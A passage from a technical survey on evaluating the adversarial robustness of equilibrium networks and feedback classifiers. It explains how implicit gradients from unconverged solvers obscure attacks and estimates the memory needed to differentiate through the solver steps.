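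$$(I - J)^{-1} = I + J + J^2 + \cdots,$$

so the implicit gradient equals backpropagation through endless repetitions of the layer at the fixed point.

The derivation relies on $z^* = f(z^*; x)$. If the solver stops before reaching the fixed point, the formula gives the derivative of something the network didn't compute. For example, let $f(z; x) = x/(1+z)$ with $x = 2$. The fixed point is $z^* = 1$, and its derivative with respect to $x$ is 1/3. For a solver that starts from $z = 0$, the table compares the derivative of the steps actually taken with the implicit formula at the state they reached.

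| Steps taken | State | Derivative of those steps | Implicit formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.111 | 0.349 |
| 4 | 0.909 | 0.240 | 0.338 |
| 8 | 0.994 | 0.323 | 0.334 |

The implicit formula gives a gradient that is more than three times too large after two steps and off by about 3% after eight. The update for $u$ also has to run long enough, or it adds its own error.

Yang and colleagues found that this matters a lot in practice. They adversarially trained equilibrium networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked them at 8/255 with ten-step PGD, using either the implicit gradient or what they call the unrolled gradient. The unrolled gradient is computed by applying the layer a few more times from the solver's final state and backpropagating through those applications.

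| Training gradient | Solver steps, forward and backward | Converged? | Attack with implicit gradient | Attack with unrolled gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit | 8 and 7 | no | 79.97% | 37.07% |
| Implicit | 50 and 50 | yes | 37.77% | 36.70% |
| Unrolled | 8 and 7 | nearly | 49.81% | 42.67% |

In the first network, applying the layer once more changed the state by over 75% of its size, so the solver was far from a fixed point. PGD with the implicit gradient slightly raised accuracy above the 78.24% measured on clean images, and 1,000 steps did no better than ten. The unrolled gradient cut accuracy by more than half, but Square, which uses no gradient, left only 5.95%. The unrolled gradient must therefore have missed many adversarial examples too. It skips the eight solver steps that produced the final state, whereas an exact gradient would go through them. Eight steps of a network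 this size should fit in the memory of an ordinary graphics card.

With 50 steps, the two gradients are nearly the same, as expected from the derivation. The last network shows that the implicit gradient can be unreliable when convergence is only approximate. Its final residual was about 4%, but attacks using the implicit gradient left it with higher accuracy than attacks using the unrolled gradient, by seven percentage points under PGD and 14 under AutoAttack (51.48% against 37.27%).

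In this group, the 79.97% is the closest to a robustness figure that depended on saving memory. Equilibrium networks use the implicit gradient because it allows training in constant memory, and an evaluator who attacks one with its standard code gets the same gradient. But Yang and colleagues presented the figure as an example of obfuscation and never claimed it as robustness.

Yang and colleagues also tested a defense that uses an intermediate state instead of the final one. The network that ran for 50 steps had 86.98% clean accuracy when it stopped early. An attack on its final state, which the defense no longer used, left 75.25% accuracy. To estimate gradients for earlier states, they updated $u$ alongside $z$ during the forward run, reusing the solver's approximation of the inverse matrix. The strongest attack using these estimates left 12.44% accuracy.

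Averaging all the intermediate states gave a better defense. Under the strongest PGD attack Yang and colleagues tried, the network in the last row then kept 47.12% accuracy, compared with 53.58% for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 of similar size. Under AutoAttack, the two were nearly equal, at 48.37% and 48.51%. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their intermediate gradients are approximate, so the equilibrium network's figures could fall further. The reversible fixed-point solvers mentioned earlier would remove this doubt, but only for networks built with them.

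### Feedback classifiers

CNN-F, by a different Huang and colleagues in 2020, and Predify, by Choksi and colleagues in 2021, add feedback connections to convolutional classifiers. Later layers predict the activity of earlier ones, and the network updates its activations over several rounds to reduce the mismatch. Unlike an equilibrium network, such a classifier can stop after a fixed number of rounds, before its activations settle. The implicit gradient would then be wrong, so the attacker should differentiate through the rounds instead.

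The state here can include the activations of many layers, so it can take much more memory to store than an image. Suppose a classifier for 224 by 224 pixel photographs updates five layers, with 64 channels at full resolution, then 128, 256, 512 and 512 channels as the resolution repeatedly halves. One state has about 6.1 million values and takes 24 MB, roughly 40 times as much as the photograph.

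A short run would still fit in memory. If the graph of each round took ten times as much memory as the state, ten rounds would need about 2.4 GB per image with ordinary backpropagation. Checkpointing every round would cut that to about 0.5 GB. The saving is smaller than for purification because the states are now a large part of the total. The attacker would need checkpointing only for large batches or for a classifier that runs for hundreds of rounds.

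Neither Croce and colleagues nor Lee and Kim re-evaluated CNN-F or Predify, so their studies don't test robustness claims that depend on memory limits for this kind of classifier. These classifiers run so few feedback rounds that an evaluator could do that test with ordinary backpropagation, adding Square or a transfer attack to catch gradients that are exact but uninformative.
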